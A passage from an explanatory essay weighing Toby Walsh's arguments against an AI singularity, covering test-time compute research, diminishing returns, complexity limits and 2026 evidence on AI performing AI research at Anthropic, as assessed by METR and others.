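The best chess programs now combine fast search with learned judgement. Stockfish has adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study of language models playing chess, gives Stockfish's rating in April 2026 as 3,652, ahead of 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. The study also reports that its authors knew of no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning about chess in words. Those models could write at length about a position, but a much smaller network with the right training played far better.

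### Language models that think for longer

Walsh writes that intelligence is "much more than thinking faster or longer about a problem". Developers of language models can now test the claim about thinking longer by varying test-time compute, the computation a finished model uses on a question, without changing the model.

In an early study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave Google's PaLM 2 model competition problems from high-school mathematics. The model either produced many solutions, which a second model scored, or repeatedly revised its own answer. Both methods required special training beforehand. The researchers sorted the questions into five difficulty groups by the model's success rate over 2,048 attempts at each question. Extra computation helped considerably on easy and medium questions and very little on the hardest. When nothing selected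 the best version, revision turned about 38% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

Snell and colleagues then compared the model with one about 14 times larger, under the same total budget for training and answering. The smaller model can spend what it saves on training, so its computation per question rises by a factor of

14 + 3 × 13 ÷ *R*,

where *R* is the amount of text that the model produces in use divided by the amount it trained on. At *R* = 0.16 the factor is about 258, and at *R* = 22 it is only about 16. The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions, especially when *R* was low. On the hardest questions, the larger model usually won. Jones had found a smoother exchange in Hex, where ten times the training compute replaced about fifteen times the test-time compute, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

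Later work extended the favourable results. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems. A separately trained scoring model guided the small one, so time alone doesn't explain the result. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty tested eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems. No single method of using the computation was always best, but performance with the best method rose steadily with the amount of computation.

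The choice of method matters because thinking for longer can make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks answers as models reason and finds that some change from right to wrong. Further thinking starts to do more harm than good sooner on easy problems than on hard ones. The effect also depends on the kind of task. In *GIM* (2026), a test covering several kinds of reasoning, moving from low to medium thinking raised scores on the test's own ability scale by 0.42 for spatial and intuitive problems but by 0.17 for problems about constraints. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which asks questions about office documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored four percentage points higher in its most thorough mode than in its lightest, but took 6.8 times as long.

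These results leave open whether longer thinking solves problems beyond the base model or only makes success more frequent. In repeated sampling, if each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model with a one in a thousand chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. More attempts don't help if *p* is zero, and they make almost no difference if it is one in a trillion. Repeated sampling therefore makes existing successes more frequent, and it is useful only if there is a way to recognise the right answer.

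A single long line of reasoning can do more than this, because each step builds on the results of earlier ones. Someone who can't multiply two large numbers at a glance can still do it on paper. Similarly, longer thinking can reach answers that the model would almost never give immediately. It still depends on the model choosing useful steps, which may be why Snell and colleagues saw so little improvement on their hardest questions. Many newer models have also been trained to reason at length, so comparing one with its base model mixes the benefit of extra time with the benefit of that training.

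Thinking time also affects how developers should train a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) budgets computing for training and repeated sampling together, and concludes that it is then best to overtrain, or train a model on more data than would otherwise be best for its size. A small model uses less computing per attempt, and the extra training makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

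### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, or "blow up", under a smooth outside force.

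If every agent worked throughout, the total was 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. The run combined fast thinking with a very large number of workers and a model that was already very good at mathematics. Measuring how much each contributed would require giving an older model the same 880,000 hours and giving this model far fewer. The result alone can't show that speed was responsible, although the work would have been of little use if it had taken until 2126.

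The origin of the method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force. If Buckmaster's account is right, the agents' speed and numbers helped them carry out a method that came from elsewhere. If OpenAI is right, speed and numbers also helped the agents find a new idea. Hal Finney had doubted that any amount of extra time would help an average person do that.

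## Walsh's five other arguments and the replies to them

The dog argument is only about speed. In his other five arguments, Walsh asks whether machines could keep improving by any means, including better software and better ways of learning.

### Why human intelligence should be the tipping point

In what he calls the anthropocentric argument, Walsh questions Bostrom's 2002 claim that human-level AI "leads quickly to greater-than-human-level" AI. People's intelligence varies a great deal, and he wonders whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that we are less special than we thought, and Walsh expects AI to show the same about our intelligence. He accepts that there may be a tipping point, but sees no reason for it to be at our level.

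In an excerpt from *2062* on Scroll.in, he argues that the tipping point is unlikely to be below the human level, because people could probably simulate a machine of that lower level today and use it to start the process. The tipping point must then be at our level or above, and it could be so far above that we aren't clever enough to build a machine that reaches it.

Yampolskiy replies that human intelligence is special because the Church–Turing thesis makes it equivalent to a universal Turing machine. But Bostrom's poodles are also universal in this sense, as is a 1980s processor with enough memory. If universality were the tipping point, machines would have passed it decades ago, yet no intelligence explosion followed.

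Everitt and colleagues summarise a better reply from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Evolution produces both the hardware and the software of a bacterium. A child can improve her software (her knowledge and ways of thinking) by going to school, but she is stuck with the brain that evolution gave her. An AI could redesign both its hardware and its software. This explains why a machine of human ability might improve itself in ways that people can't, without assuming that human intelligence is special in itself.

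The human level also matters in practice because people currently do most of the thinking behind better AI, and a machine that matches them can take over that work. A rough answer to Walsh's question about which human to pass is therefore a competent AI researcher. Whether progress would then run away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### Doing a task and improving the ability to do it

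Walsh considers the meta-intelligence argument one of his strongest. He thinks proponents of the singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. Chalmers wrote that if we produce an AI by machine learning, we will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and get a more intelligent system. Walsh replies that learning algorithms have improved slowly and with difficulty, and that they often stop getting better at a task however much researchers adjust them.

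His example in *2062* is Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do. The system still takes as long to learn Mandarin as it did before. Becoming good at transcription did not improve its underlying deep-learning algorithm, which people improved by thinking hard about it.

Walsh also points to people, whose IQ scores have risen only slowly over the past century and who find learning a second language as painful as ever. The 2016 version includes the claim that we use only a fraction of our brains' capabilities. Walsh removed this claim for *AI Magazine* but kept the conclusion he had drawn from it, that electronic brains might "never get beyond a fraction of their fundamental capabilities". The comparison with people is weak because, as Tegmark argues, nobody can open up their own brain and try a different design, whereas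 a programmer can do this to a neural network in an afternoon.

Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence is by definition better than people in every domain, so it would be better at AI research too. He still calls this objection probably the strongest of Walsh's six, because nobody knows how far intelligence can be improved.

His reply does answer the Deep Speech 2 example. Transcribing Mandarin isn't AI research, so we wouldn't expect a system that does it well to advance AI research. For a system that designs learning algorithms, the two abilities Walsh distinguishes are the same. But even if a machine were better than any person at this research, each improvement could still be harder to make than the last.

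### Gains that shrink

Walsh says that people who expect a singularity usually assume that each generation of machines will be better than the last by a constant fraction. In his experience of AI, the early gains come easily and the later ones don't. Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 1, gains ½, and then gains half as much each time as the time before. Its intelligence approaches

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2.

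The machine can keep improving itself forever without doubling its original intelligence. Extra speed would bring it close to that limit sooner but could not raise the limit.

Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up to an unlimited total. In the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, every term is smaller than the one before, yet the sum eventually passes any number you choose. But the sum grows slowly. It needs 12,367 terms to pass 10, and reaching each further whole number takes about 2.7 times as many terms as reaching the one before. A machine that started at 1 and gained 10% each time would pass 10 after 25 improvements. The harmonic series therefore grows without limit, but it doesn't grow exponentially, which Walsh's definition of the singularity requires.

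Faster generations don't solve the problem either. On Chalmers's schedule, each generation takes half as long as the last, so the 80th would have to be finished in about 10<sup>−16</sup> seconds, the time light takes to travel about 30 nanometres. The sum of the first 80 terms is still slightly less than 5.

Neither series is evidence about real machines. Yampolskiy thinks it just as possible that returns won't diminish at all, since a system that keeps improving might also find better improvements. He gives no evidence for those odds, and in the earlier paper he quotes, he expected diminishing returns to set in quickly.

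Returns might also diminish because the subject gets harder. Walsh quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who used the term "complexity brake" for the growing need for specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as people understand a natural system more deeply. Even if AI improved exponentially, the problems it had to solve to improve further might get harder even faster.

### Limits on any mind

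Walsh's next argument is that intelligence may have a ceiling. Physics limits every machine, since nothing travels faster than light. He expects those limits to be much higher for electronics than for brains, but he thinks complex systems may also have limits of their own. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships that researchers inferred from the brain sizes and group sizes of primates.

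Yampolskiy agrees that there are limits but says they may be so far above us that an intelligence explosion would never visibly reach them. Walsh partly concedes this, writing that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, and equally little reason to think the limit is far beyond it. He also predicts superhuman AI, which implies that the limit is at least somewhat above us. In chess it is well above us, since programs are now rated hundreds of points higher than any person. A limit would prevent a singularity only if machines reached it before they far exceeded us, and Walsh gives no argument that they would.

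Everitt and colleagues reply by citing Bostrom's million-fold speed-up. A limit on the quality of thought need not limit its speed, so a mind that could never think more deeply than we do might still do centuries of our work in a day.

In the computational complexity argument, Walsh says that even exponential improvement is no match for some problems. Checking every possible selection from *n* items takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. A machine that runs a million times faster can handle *x* more items, where

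2<sup>*x*</sup> = 1,000,000, so *x* = 6 ÷ log<sub>10</sub> 2 ≈ 19.9.

If the machine could handle 50 items before, it can now handle about 70. If computing power doubles every two years, the machine gains one item every two years. For some problems of this kind, such as choosing numbers that add up to a given total, better methods take only about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps. With one of those, the original machine could handle 100 items, given enough memory. The example supports the dog argument, because the better method adds 50 items, while a million-fold increase in speed adds only about 20.

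Some problems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm, however fast, can always answer them correctly. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve such problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. This seems right, since people can't solve undecidable problems either and have still improved computers. Walsh himself notes that complexity theory is largely about worst cases, while AI mostly relies on rules of thumb that work in practice, though these have limits too. His argument would rule out a singularity only if designing a better mind were one of the intractable problems, and he doesn't show that it is.

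Yampolskiy also suggests that quantum computers or "hypercomputers" might avoid the limits, but this is less convincing. A quantum computer can't decide undecidable problems, and it still needs about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps to search 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities that have no helpful structure. A hypercomputer is a machine that could compute what no Turing machine can, but nobody has built one.

### AI research done by AI

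Walsh wrote in his book *2062*, "We have not yet built any self-improving machines." By 2026, AI was doing a good deal of AI research, which makes it possible to test his arguments about meta-intelligence and diminishing returns.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own research AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks from its July records, and Claude models rated them, so the 26% is partly Claude's assessment of itself.

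The independent evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether this had sped up progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on a combined scale of many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

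If METR is right, the meta-intelligence argument has a serious problem. Unlike Deep Speech 2, Claude is good at tasks that go into building its successors, and doing them has made those successors arrive sooner.

The same figures also show strongly diminishing returns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers must have become. Suppose that half of the models' improvement normally comes from more training compute and half from better software. If training compute grows as before, software progress has to triple for the total to double, because ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and experimental compute matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about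 ten because researchers find the easy ideas first.

Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is a mild form of Bostrom's speed superintelligence. On these estimates, speeding up very capable people tenfold roughly doubles the pace of progress. The tenfold figure is uncertain, and Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelve. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa's models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the code is as good as it used to be.

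### Faster research and runaway growth

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway. In a simple model, the percentage growth rate of AI software quality, *A*, is proportional to *A*<sup>*a* − *b*</sup>, where *a* is how strongly better AI adds to the research effort and *b* is how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If *a* is larger than *b*, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the curve resembles Walsh's 1/(1 − *t*). If they are equal, growth is exponential. If *a* is smaller, the percentage growth rate falls, even if AI does all the research.

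We can't tell from one doubling of the pace which of these cases we are in, because a single large boost to research would also double it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But several people doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration so far.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing<sup>0.45</sup>. Tripling progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if computing is fixed, but only three times the labour if computing also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is then below 50%.

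nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused this. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic got the same one-off benefit a year later, and each company has sped up once. This fits the work of the research group Epoch AI, which found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models.

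There is a similar dispute about OpenAI's own data. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, before it learns to reason at length. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Steadily diminishing returns would have slowed the fall. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. It may then have fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the fall will slow again when the backlog of research runs out.

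Tests of research skill give mixed results too. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes eight open-ended AI research problems on which a model designs and interprets experiments while a separate coding agent runs them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experimental computing of the best human expert to reach the same score (2.3 times the efficiency, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37). The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores show no such acceleration and still double about every 14.6 months. So how dramatic the progress looks depends on the scale, as Walsh's quibble about logarithms would suggest.

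TasteVal gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can choose a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 50% for guessing. AI would need this kind of judgement to run a research process entirely by itself, and in August 2026 people were still better at it.

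### Walsh's forecasts

In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, by 2046 or 2056. In his 2018 book *2062*, he wrote that computers would take at least half a century, and perhaps a century or more, just to match people, because this would require breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict. That put the easier achievement in 2068 at the earliest, which is later than his 2016 estimate for superhuman AI and six years after the date in the book's title.

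Forecast timelines have since become much shorter. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Cotra says that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli and nostalgebraist give reasons to doubt that the acceleration will compound.

Some people in the industry think the singularity is already under way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an IMF audience in October 2026 to expect rapid change, and in *Import AI 477* (2026) he calls it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". Clark's claim is premature by Walsh's definition, because the singularity requires a machine that can redesign itself, and Claude did none of Anthropic's measured research with full autonomy. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the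 frontier*, Clark's colleague Kaplan (2026) writes that recursive self-improvement without human oversight is something "we must avoid", so he evidently thinks it is still avoidable.

Walsh's prediction that we might have to program superhuman machines "painfully ourselves" has held up less well than his doubts about runaway growth. People still direct the research at Anthropic, but Claude now leads about a quarter of it.
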